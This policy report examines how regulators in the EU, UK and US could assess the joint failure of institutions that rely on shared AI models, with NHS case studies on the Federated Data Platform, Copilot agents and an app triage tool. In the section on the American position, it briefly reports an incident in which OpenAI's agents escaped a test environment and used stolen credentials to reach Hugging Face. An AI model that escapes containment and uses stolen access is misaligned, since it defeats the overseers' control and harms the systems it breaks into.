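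The council would also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the software. Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system could affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer then notifies the national authority of the result.

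The authority will therefore collect many local assessments. It could use them to compare how councils protect claimants, or to find harms that several had overlooked. But each one covers only the deployer's own process, so even a complete set would not show how many councils share a base model or what would happen if all their claims software failed in the same week.

### The test of 10,000 business users

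The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models are already in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendments did not defer them, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every provider must give downstream vendors enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. If a model poses "systemic risk" as the Act defines it, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce possible systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

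That sounds like a system-level assessment, and the Act requires it to include risks arising from the model's use. However, the Act defines systemic risk by what the most advanced models can do, and the four risks in its code of practice do not include joint failure among deployers. A provider could follow the code conscientiously without checking whether forty hospitals have the same backup.

The Act comes closest to counting shared use in Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which is presumed once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

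The number of registered business users could be very misleading. Suppose 50 vendors build products on a model and each sells to 400 institutions. The model then serves 20,000 institutions, but its provider may have only 50 registered business users. Another model might have 10,000 registered users, mostly florists and small shops trying it out, and its loss would do little harm. The count also doesn't distinguish a hospital that can manage without the model for two days from a housing association that can manage for four hours.

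The count hardly matters for the biggest models, because the Act already presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the leading models exceed that threshold. The Commission could designate a smaller model because many institutions use it, but the provider would then have to assess the same narrowly defined risks as the providers of the biggest models.

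No duty in the Act directly covers ordinary deployers failing together, but some will produce useful data. Vendors of high-risk systems will have to collect evidence of how their products perform after sale and, where relevant, analyse how those products interact with other AI systems. Public bodies will have to register, in an EU database, most of the listed high-risk systems they use. An assessor could then count the councils that use one product, but would still have to ask which products share a base model.

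Cecchetti and colleagues see a similar gap. They find it understandable that the Act concentrates on protecting individuals, but warn that current rules may not do enough to address systemic risk in the financial sense.

### Direct oversight of suppliers in finance

Financial authorities take a more direct approach and oversee some of the suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets used those registers to choose which suppliers to designate as critical. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) summarises the criteria, which include the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier and how concentrated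 that reliance is.

The authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg. Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* still put the number at 19 in the summer of 2026. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models.

According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, oversight includes annual risk analyses and on-site inspections, and the EU authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors. That is fewer than two for each of these very large companies, though national authorities also contribute staff. A supplier outside the list can apply to join it, so an AI developer could volunteer for oversight to reassure banks.

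Under DORA, the authorities can fine a supplier that withholds information, but can only recommend changes to how it operates. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service. This threat is least convincing against the most important suppliers, because an authority would hesitate to cut off one that hundreds of banks can't replace.

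Britain's critical third parties regime gives regulators stronger powers. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation.

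The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as its first critical third parties, effective 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, whose services include investment technology, market data and payments. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the government expects the total to stay small.

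As in the EU, no stand-alone AI developer is on the list. Parliament's Treasury Committee had wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The Bank of England replied in April that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability, but that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk. It added that the risk could grow quickly. By July the Bank's view had changed, and its Financial Policy Committee said that advances in AI had significantly increased risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

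There is a reasonable case for designating a large AI developer soon. Oakes said in a Bank of England speech in May 2026 that financial institutions generally rely on outside providers for AI, particularly for the most powerful models. Outside suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that British financial firms rate as most important. But many firms may reach these models through cloud companies that regulators already oversee, and a widely used model may do no urgent work. The regulators should therefore find out which functions would stop without the model, and how soon that would matter, before recommending a developer for designation.

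Designation would also help more with outages than with shared errors. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that oversight covers only the resilience of a supplier's services to financial firms. A model that mishandles double-barrelled surnames at every bank may never go offline, so its supplier could have an excellent resilience record. Someone would still have to compare the banks' errors to find that fault.

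PwC Legal notes that firms remain fully responsible for their own resilience under DORA even when the authorities oversee a supplier directly, and the FCA says much the same about Britain. These rules address a common objection to central oversight, that deployers will relax once regulators are watching their supplier. The FCA also points out that designation is different from authorisation, the licence that regulators give to a bank.

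A rule about responsibility can't stop a busy manager from treating an official list as a recommendation. Supervisors could make that harder by stating publicly what they did not examine and asking each firm to demonstrate its own fallback. The opposite mistake is to ignore every supplier that isn't on the list. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reminds its members that the Bank expects resilience from other important technology suppliers too.

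A fairer complaint is that work could be duplicated, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg are on both the EU and British lists and two sets of inspectors could ask them for the same evidence. The British regulators have signed an agreement with the EU authorities to coordinate and share information, which should help. Someone also has to pay for the inspectors. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that a British consultation on recovering these costs is open until 19 January 2027.

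### The American position

The United States has no equivalent list of critical suppliers. The 1962 Bank Service Company Act lets federal banking agencies examine services that outside companies perform for banks, but it is less clear that the act covers a model developer that has no contract with any bank.

The agencies have been reluctant to write rules for newer kinds of AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they spent the year excluding agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, from their guidance. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely. Harker used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, so he knows what examiners can do in an individual bank.

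*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators are already asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. If the regulators also asked every bank which base models and cloud regions it uses, and compared the answers, they could begin to map shared dependencies without any new law.

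In September 2026, 26 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, asked Congress for much more. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists five demands:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts
- a uniform government response to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced people who are free of the pressure to maximise profit
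- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no federal override of state laws, and power for state officials to enforce federal protections

The letter followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, a library of open-source AI models. The attorneys general warned of threats to the financial system and critical infrastructure, but their main concern was what a dangerous model might do, and none of their five demands calls for a count of the institutions that depend on a model. The second demand would help most with joint failures. If a faulty update harmed patients and bank customers in several states, separate local inquiries might each blame a different product. A single public investigation could trace the damage to one cause, but only after people had been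 harmed.

### Duties by role, or oversight from above

Software companies would prefer lawmakers to match each duty to a company's role. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, published by the Business Software Alliance in June 2026, argues that a company should be responsible for what it can see and control, because a duty to manage anything else is unworkable. It adds that customers are safer when the company best placed to find a problem has to deal with it. Privacy law already works this way, with different duties for controllers and processors of personal data.

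This is persuasive for most risks. The provider of a base model can't know whether doctors at a particular surgery read their notes, and the surgery can't inspect the model's training. If the law made both responsible for everything, each would produce a lot of paperwork about things it couldn't change.

By BSA's own account, developers generally lack information about how other companies use their models. Integrators, BSA's term for vendors that build a model into a product, know what they changed but usually can't see how the model was developed or how it is later used. Deployers know their own use. Nobody in the chain can see all the deployers at once, so if duties go only to these three roles, no one has to assess the risk that deployers will fail together.

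Supervisors base their case on that gap. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, says that when thousands of firms share a provider, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Cecchetti and colleagues add that the main AI developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors, so a supervisor who questions only banks gets answers second-hand.

The two positions are compatible if the supervisor counts as another role with its own duty. BSA's reasoning implies that the body with every institution's records should assess joint failures, because it is best placed to see them. That body should not repeat the hospital's hazard log or the provider's tests, because it is badly placed to do either.

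In October 2025, a British taskforce of authorities and companies published a "shared responsibility model", which the Bank of England describes as an agreed baseline for managing security risks between AI providers and financial firms. It helps a bank and its provider decide who does what, but someone still has to assess the risks across all the banks.

### Dividing the work

Each sector's supervisor should make the system-level assessment. It can require institutions to answer its questions, and it understands the work well enough to know how a late payment differs from a late cancer referral. Deployers should still assess their own use of the model, and providers should keep testing it and managing its updates.

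A supervisor can still do a lot without authority over the AI developer. For example, it could forbid banks to rely on a model for urgent payments unless the provider gives three months' notice of withdrawal or the banks have a backup that could serve them all at once. A provider that wanted the banks' business would have a reason to agree to the notice period. This works less well for small clinics, because a large provider might hardly miss their business, so a national health authority may need to negotiate on behalf of them all.

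The whole arrangement depends on the right information reaching the right people:

| From | To | Information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Vendors, deployers and supervisors | Model version, planned changes, known faults, retirement date | Before a change, or at once if a fault is dangerous |
| Vendor | Deployers and supervisor | Base model, cloud region and backup | At purchase and after any change |
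| Deployer | Supervisor | Each function, how long it can stop, its fallback, and errors with dates and versions | Yearly, and promptly after a serious error |
| Supervisor | Deployers | Shared faults, fallbacks that would fail together, results of joint rehearsals | As soon as they are useful |
| Supervisor | Cross-sector authority | For each component, how many functions would stop, how soon harm would start, and the outside help they would need | Yearly, and during an incident |
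| Cross-sector authority | Supervisors and providers | Overlaps between sectors, and requests for notice or staged updates | Whenever it finds a dangerous overlap |

A single confidential filing with the supervisor could mean less work than the present system. If 200 hospitals each send the same vendor ten questions about its suppliers, the vendor receives 2,000 questions. With a filing, it could answer the ten once and update its answers when something changes. The hospitals would still need to test the product on their own patients.

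Vendors will object that the choice of base model is a trade secret. The supervisor has to know it, but a hospital may only need to know that its main product and its backup would fail together. In a market with few models, the hospital could often guess which one the products share, but that loss of secrecy seems minor compared with the benefit of learning that a backup is useless.

Failures that cross sectors are the hardest to assign to an assessor, because a central bank can't order a hospital to fill in its register. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI failure in an energy grid or telephone network that stops digital payments and causes a financial crisis. A financial supervisor might examine every bank carefully and still miss that risk.

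Separate sector assessments have the same weakness as separate hospital plans. Suppose that during an outage a region's hospitals would need 120 temporary typists for urgent letters and its councils would need 60. The agencies have 150, so the health supervisor and the councils' supervisor each approve their own sector's plan. If both sectors use the same model, they will ask for 180 typists at once, and neither supervisor could have discovered the shortage from its own records.

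A cross-sector authority could use very little data to find dependencies that sectors share. It needs no patient records, contracts or names of individual hospitals, but every supervisor must use the same codes for models and cloud regions. Otherwise, the authority can't match "Model X" in one register with a vendor's brand name in another. It should concentrate on the few components whose loss would stop urgent work in several sectors.

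In the EU, the Commission's AI Office is the nearest thing to such an authority. The Commission supervises general-purpose models in all sectors, and it can demand information from providers, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict it. It has no list of the hospitals and banks that use each model. But it can update the criteria in Annex XIII without a new act of Parliament, so it could start counting the institutions that use a model through vendors, including those that would stop urgent work without it. Sector supervisors would still have to tell the Commission which of these institutions depend on the same typists.

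## A worked case from national health services

NHS England publishes many of its risk assessments, so readers can follow a real system from one hospital's paperwork to the question of what would happen if every hospital lost it. The fullest set covers the NHS Federated Data Platform, which gives staff a single view of information that hospitals keep in separate systems. Without it, someone scheduling an operation may have to search several systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatre is free, as Powell explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026).

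The platform shows how layers of assessment work when many institutions share a component, but because it isn't an AI model, it can't show how a shared model's errors overlap. Two other NHS projects are more relevant to that problem because they involve one AI service shared by many organisations. One is Microsoft's Copilot, and the other is a planned tool in the NHS App that will advise patients where to go for care.

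### Many copies of one platform

Palantir, an American software company, leads the group of suppliers that provides the platform, under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. Each hospital trust or integrated care board that joins gets its own copy, and NHS England runs national copies for itself. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, 168 trusts and 24 clusters of care boards have signed up. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says the contract could fund up to 240 organisations.

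Each local copy of the Federated Data Platform holds the data that one organisation chooses to put there, and no data moves to another copy unless the organisation that controls it approves. But every copy uses the same underlying software, according to NHS England's *Overarching data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the Federated Data Platform (FDP)*. Organisations use that software for different purposes through add-on "products". The approved uses are treating people on waiting lists, coordinating care, vaccination, planning services for a local population, and managing supplies.

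An assessor could therefore fill in much of the dependency map in an afternoon. Every organisation depends on Palantir's software and on IQVIA's tool for registering incoming data. All the copies run on cloud services in the UK. NHS England (2024) lists a review of the platform's configuration by Amazon Web Services among the security checks, which suggests that at least part of the platform runs on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's cloud business is also on the Treasury's list of suppliers critical to British finance, so a hospital tracking cancer patients and a bank screening payments may share a cloud supplier.

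### Four layers of assessment

The overarching DPIA covers what all the copies share, such as how data enter and leave the platform, who is responsible for them and how the suppliers protect them. NHS England wrote it partly so that nobody would have to describe these things again for every product.

The next assessment down covers the data model, a shared set of definitions for things like "patient" and "encounter". The model contains no data when an organisation receives it. A separate DPIA covers the data NHS England puts into its national copy, while trusts cover their own data in their product assessments.

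Each product then has its own DPIA, which describes the data it uses and why. For products that trusts run locally, NHS England provides a template, and each trust completes it or writes its own. *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment Local Template* (Holmes and Imoebe, 2025) is the version for Cancer 360, a product that began at one London trust in 2022. The product collects information from up to eight kinds of hospital system, including radiology and pathology, and shows staff the progress and next steps of each patient with suspected cancer. It makes no automated decisions.

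The template has blanks for details only the trust can know: which systems supply the data, how staff get and lose access, how long the trust keeps the data, and what it would do if the product stopped working. This is a sensible way to divide the work. Groups of doctors' practices in the South West complete a similar "local implementation document".

The risks in a local product data protection impact assessment (DPIA) apply only to the local organisation, and those in a national product DPIA apply only to NHS England. Only the overarching DPIA covers risks relevant to every copy, so it ought to include an estimate of what would happen if all the copies failed together.

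### What the twelve risks cover

NHS England identified twelve risks in the overarching DPIA and scored them in a separate table. The last column below is this report's addition and applies the four questions about proportional harm, independence, control and repeated contact with the same person.

| Risk | NHS England's score for likelihood and severity | Who is best placed to assess it |
|---|---|---|
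| 1. People with access misuse data | Remote, significant | Each organisation |
| 2. An organisation keeps data too long | Remote, minimal | Each organisation |
| 3. Policies and procedures are too weak | Remote, significant | Each organisation |
| 4. Technical security is too weak | Remote, significant | NHS England, for the shared software |
| 5. Nobody has tested the safeguards enough | Remote, significant | NHS England, with local tests |
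| 6. Someone identifies people from data without names | Remote, significant | Each organisation, and NHS England for combined data |
| 7. Poor explanations lose public trust | Possible, minimal | NHS England |
| 8. Users lose access to the platform, delaying care | Remote, significant | Both |
| 9. Data leak when organisations share them | Remote, significant | The organisations that share |
| 10. Poor data cause errors | Remote, significant | Each organisation, except for faults in the data model |
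| 11. Continuity plans are inadequate | Remote, significant | Both |
| 12. Users try to get in from abroad | Remote, significant | NHS England |

The scored table adds a thirteenth risk, that earlier publicity did not fully explain how NHS England uses the platform. After allowing for the controls, NHS England rated all thirteen risks low.

Many of these risks belong with the individual organisations. For example, a trust can check whether a former employee still has a login, regardless of what happens at other trusts. Public confidence is different, because patients may not distinguish one trust's copy from another's. If a scandal at one hospital led people across England to withhold their data, every organisation would lose some of the information it uses for planning.

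The loss of access in risk 8 is the clearest candidate for a system-level assessment. NHS England lists two controls, which require continuity plans from Palantir and from each organisation that uses the platform. It lists the risk as common to all the organisations but doesn't assess what would happen if they failed together: how many would lose access at once, how long they could manage, or whether their plans depend on the same outside help.

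Every trust could correctly write "remote" in its own file whether the trusts would fail separately or all at once, just as each of the 100 hospitals had a 1% risk in both cases.

The controls for risk 8 also rely on continuity plans, which may be inadequate (risk 11). The control listed for risk 11 is that Palantir and the NHS organisations are obliged to have plans, but the table doesn't show that anybody has tested them, either separately or together.

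The problem is worse in the Cancer 360 template, where Holmes and Imoebe have already rated the loss of the platform as remote in likelihood, significant in severity and low in overall risk. The trust still has to confirm a bracketed sentence saying that it has a continuity plan, and complete a bracketed section on the effect on patients. A hurried trust could therefore record a low risk before working out what its staff would do if the platform failed.

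Trusts also share templates, so an oversight in a template can spread to every trust. Central paperwork does contain mistakes. In June 2026 a health minister apologised because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, incorrect details about access to the platform (Digital Health, *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026). The minister described it as a documentation error that had not affected the access controls.

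People in the NHS may still have thought about a national outage. A DPIA exists to protect people's data and rights, and resilience is only a small part of that. NHS England keeps its detailed security policies private, and the suppliers' continuity plans may go much further than a two-line entry in a table. But a trust that reads only the published DPIAs would not learn whether its fallback would work during a failure that also affected neighbouring trusts.

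### Estimating the loss of Cancer 360

If Cancer 360 stopped, staff could go back to gathering information from the original systems. Suppose a trust is following 1,000 patients and each takes ten minutes to look up. That is about 170 hours of work, or a little over two days for ten people. If 100 trusts did the same with their own staff, the total would be about 17,000 hours. The harm would be roughly proportional to the number of trusts, so NHS England could estimate it by adding up the local figures.

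This no longer holds if the trusts plan to borrow staff from one another, or if the outage lasts long enough for patients to miss treatment and need more care later. Some cancer patients also transfer between trusts during diagnosis. If only one trust loses its list, the other can often say where the patient is, but this is harder if both lose their lists.

Some information would be missing even from the source systems. Staff type some notes directly into Cancer 360, such as who should book a scan, by when, and why it is late, and the product does not copy them back. This is hard to reconcile with Holmes and Imoebe's statement elsewhere in the template that the source systems maintain all the data. A trust should find out which is right before an outage, perhaps by having one team work without the product for a morning and counting the patients whose next step nobody can find.

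NHS England's national copies run on the same software, so a fault in it could also remove some of the information NHS England would use to coordinate a response. Someone should check that the list of affected trusts, and the phone numbers of the people in charge there, are stored somewhere else.

### Leaving a shared supplier

Unlike an outage, a change of supplier is permanent. The decision about Palantir's contract in November 2026 provides some evidence of how hard it is for a whole health service to leave its supplier.

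NHS England initially committed to three years with Palantir from March 2024, with options to extend by two years and then twice by one year. To leave in March 2027, it had to tell Palantir by December 2026. A review found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would continue until 2029. *One end date is not an exit* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) gives the government's reason as continuity of care. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid over-dependence (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026).

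Everyone who has commented on how hard it would be to leave the contract has a stake in the answer. In March, Palantir's UK executive vice-chair said that ending it early would "harm patient care" (*Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract*, Digital Health, 2026). Foxglove, which campaigns against the company's role in the NHS, sees the extension as a sign of lock-in, where the customer can no longer easily change supplier. In Foxglove's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026) writes that this looks "disturbingly like what has now happened". NHS England and Palantir maintain that the contract includes safeguards against lock-in.

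The contract provides for an exit. A ministerial answer published by UK Parliament describes controls to support the transition and keep services running if the contract ends. Foxglove argues that the government could have ended the contract in 2027 because Palantir would have had to provide up to 24 months of bridging support. If that is right, the government never faced a four-month deadline. The full 24 months of support after March 2027 would have lasted until March 2029, when the extended contract ends. We can't tell from this whether bridging support would have been as good as the full service, or what it would have cost.

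The new timetable also looks tight. The government plans to start choosing a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. If it starts on 1 July, it will finish around the beginning of January 2029, about three months before the contract ends, and if it starts in October, it will finish after the contract ends. Unless the 18 months includes the move to the new supplier, the NHS would have less time for that move than the four months the review considered too short. It could use the bridging support or another one-year extension, but either would prolong its dependence on the current supplier.

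Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) reports that the association and its allies want an exit plan now, before the NHS has chosen a replacement. That seems right, because much of the plan doesn't depend on who the new supplier is. NHS England could already list which products each trust uses, which data exist only on the platform, and how many trusts the available engineers could move in a month.

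Only a national body can make that plan. Using the platform is voluntary, so one trust could stop with some effort and help from specialists. If 168 trusts had to move by the same date, they would all want the same specialists. If those specialists could move eight trusts a month, the last trust would wait 21 months, although each trust might have been told correctly that its own move would take a few weeks.

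Concentration also matters beyond one contract. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (June 2026) called Palantir the most concerning example of the public sector's reliance on a few large suppliers, and named Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as others. The committee wanted the government to end the NHS contract in 2027. Its argument is partly about foreign control, which is separate from how often a system fails, but to address either, the government needs to know who depends on what.

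### Copilot on the NHS's Microsoft service

NHS organisations share a Microsoft service called NHS.net Connect for email and documents. Copilot Studio, part of this service, lets staff build AI assistants, known as agents, with little programming. NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) covers these agents rather than Copilot as a whole.

NHS England is responsible for how the service is set up, and each organisation is responsible for the data it enters. Accenture, a consultancy, runs the service for NHS England, with Microsoft as its subcontractor. Local organisations decide what their staff may use agents for, and must write a further DPIA if a particular use needs one. A trust that uses an agent for clinical work may also need a safety case under DCB0160.

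Here the shared component is a language model. The agents mostly use Microsoft's UK service for running OpenAI's models. If that service fails or runs short of capacity, Microsoft may process requests in the EU instead. This backup would help with an outage in Britain but probably not with shared errors. During an outage, every trust that had promised patients that their data would stay in the UK might break that promise at the same time. When an agent uses Microsoft's Bing search, some data may go to the United States.

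Suppose three trusts each build an agent. The first answers nurses' questions about local medicines policy, the second summarises referral letters from family doctors, and the third sorts patients' complaints. The table applies the four questions to some things that could go wrong.

| Risk | Is harm proportional? | Are failures independent? | Can the trust see and control the cause? | Could one patient meet it at several trusts? | Who should assess it |
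|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent relies on an out-of-date local policy | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | The trust |
| Staff accept summaries without reading the letters | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | The trust |
| The model tends to leave allergies out of summaries | Not if one summary feeds another | No | It sees some errors, but not the cause | Yes | NHS England, using trusts' reports |
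| Every agent stops working | Only while trusts can cope with their own staff | No | No | Yes | NHS England, using trusts' fallback plans |
| A central update changes how agents behave | Depends on the task | No | It can see the effects | Yes | NHS England, with tests by trusts |

The first trust can handle an out-of-date policy by itself. It chose the documents the agent consults, it can replace them, and its mistake does not affect agents elsewhere. NHS England would only get in the way by assessing every trust's medicines policy.

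The cause of missing allergies is harder to identify. The second trust can find its error rate by comparing summaries with the original letters, and it should, because nobody else has the letters. But it can't tell whether the cause is its instructions to the agent or a weakness in the model. If other trusts also build agents for referral letters, NHS England could test all the agents on the same invented letters and compare what they leave out. If they all miss the same allergies, rewriting the instructions at one trust won't be enough.

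The same error may also affect a patient more than once. Someone with kidney disease and a heart condition might attend two trusts, and the second might receive a letter based on the first one's summary. If that summary left out an allergy, the second trust's summary would leave it out too, however well its agent worked. Each trust would count one faulty summary, but the patient would also have lost the chance for one hospital to catch the other's mistake.

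For outages, NHS England needs to know what each agent does and how long the trust could manage without it. It is unusually well placed to find out, because central administrators must review and approve every agent before a trust can publish it. They could use the approval form to ask what task the agent does, how soon its loss would harm anyone, and what staff would do instead. The answers would form a register like those financial firms must keep, and a supervisor could search it for fallback plans that depend on the same people.

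NHS England can also use approval to keep some tasks off the service. It already states that NHS.net Connect must not replace a patient record system, and it has decided that agents should not act autonomously. It could refuse to approve an agent for urgent work unless the trust had shown that staff could take over within an hour.

Separate workspaces for each organisation help contain some failures. A badly designed agent at one trust need not affect the others, and central rules limit which systems an agent can connect to. But the workspaces do not protect the trusts from a fault in the model or in Microsoft's service.

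### A triage tool for the whole country

The government also plans to add an AI triage tool to the NHS App to advise patients whether they need a family doctor, a pharmacist or an emergency department. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that the tool should reach 200,000 patients in its first year and every user of the app by April 2028. The government said that a trial at a Sussex practice had cut telephone queues by 29%, but it had not published the results independently by July.

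A gradual start is good for finding mistakes that affect individual patients, but much less good for finding out how those mistakes affect hospitals. Suppose each of the 200,000 patients uses the tool once in the first year, and it wrongly sends 2% of them to an emergency department. That makes 4,000 unnecessary visits, or about one a fortnight at each of 150 departments, which nobody would notice. If the tool later handles 20 million requests a year with the same error rate, each department will get about seven extra patients a day.

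The error rate per patient has not changed, so an accuracy test would give the same result both times. Whether seven extra patients matter depends on how full the department is. On a quiet day they might add a few minutes to the wait, but in a bad week in January they could delay ambulances. The harm is not proportional to the number of errors, and someone has to estimate it for the hospitals as a group.

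An outage would have a similar effect on doctors' practices. If the tool reduced telephone calls by 29% and practices cut their reception staff to match, then without it the remaining staff would get roughly 40% more calls than they could handle. All the practices would have this problem on the same morning, so patients who gave up on one could not easily get through to another service. Practices might therefore keep more receptionists than they need on an ordinary day, but that would reduce the savings.

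Local assessors still have work to do. A practice knows that its nearest pharmacy closes at noon on Saturday, or that many of its patients have trouble describing symptoms in English. It can test whether the tool gives sensible advice to those patients. But it can't work out how many people the tool will send to the local hospital, because patients from dozens of other practices go there too.

### The National Commission's recommendations

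Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a commission to advise on how the law should deal with AI in health care. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government promised a separate response on how it would act on them. Two NHS doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, launched the report, according to the official press release, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

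HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the commission's proposals. The commission mainly argues that current rules suit products that stay the same after approval, whereas AI products change often and perform differently from place to place. It wants regulation to continue throughout a product's life and to be "system-wide", with separate responsibilities for manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators. It recommends that contracts set out who controls which risks, so that hospital staff do not end up responsible for everything after the sale, and that health departments produce a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to use a product.

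Much of this would improve deployment-level assessments. ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme that worked on the commission's public dialogues, rightly says that an institution must ask both whether a model is safe and whether the specific people using it are doing so safely in their setting and for their purpose. A trust with a good contract and a proper toolbox would be better able to answer.

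The commission uses "system-wide" to mean a division of duties across the health service, not an assessment of the system as a whole. HTN describes no recommendation to count how many hospitals depend on one model, or to estimate what would happen if they all lost it. A shared-responsibility model could include this work, since regulators and national bodies also share the responsibility, but somebody would have to assign it to one of them.

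The commission's proposals on reporting would be the most useful for finding joint failures. It recommends more regular reports on how AI medical devices perform, a way for manufacturers to report that a device is getting worse, better information sharing, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices. In the commission's research, 65% of respondents thought monitoring after a product goes on sale needed to improve.

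This leaves a gap, though, because many shared AI tools may not count as medical devices. Under new MHRA guidance on scribes, also reported by HTN, the current definition of a device excludes some products that only transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. This is narrower than NHS England's guidance, which treated tools that summarise as probably devices. The commission proposes to clarify the definition, and it thinks some products that makers now register in the lowest class need closer oversight.

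A Copilot agent that summarises referral letters could fall outside the device rules for the same reason such a scribe could. If it left allergies out of its summaries at thirty trusts, the error might never appear in manufacturers' reports on medical devices. NHS England should therefore collect error reports for every tool, whether or not it is legally a device, and group them by the underlying model and version. It could start with the agents it already has to approve.
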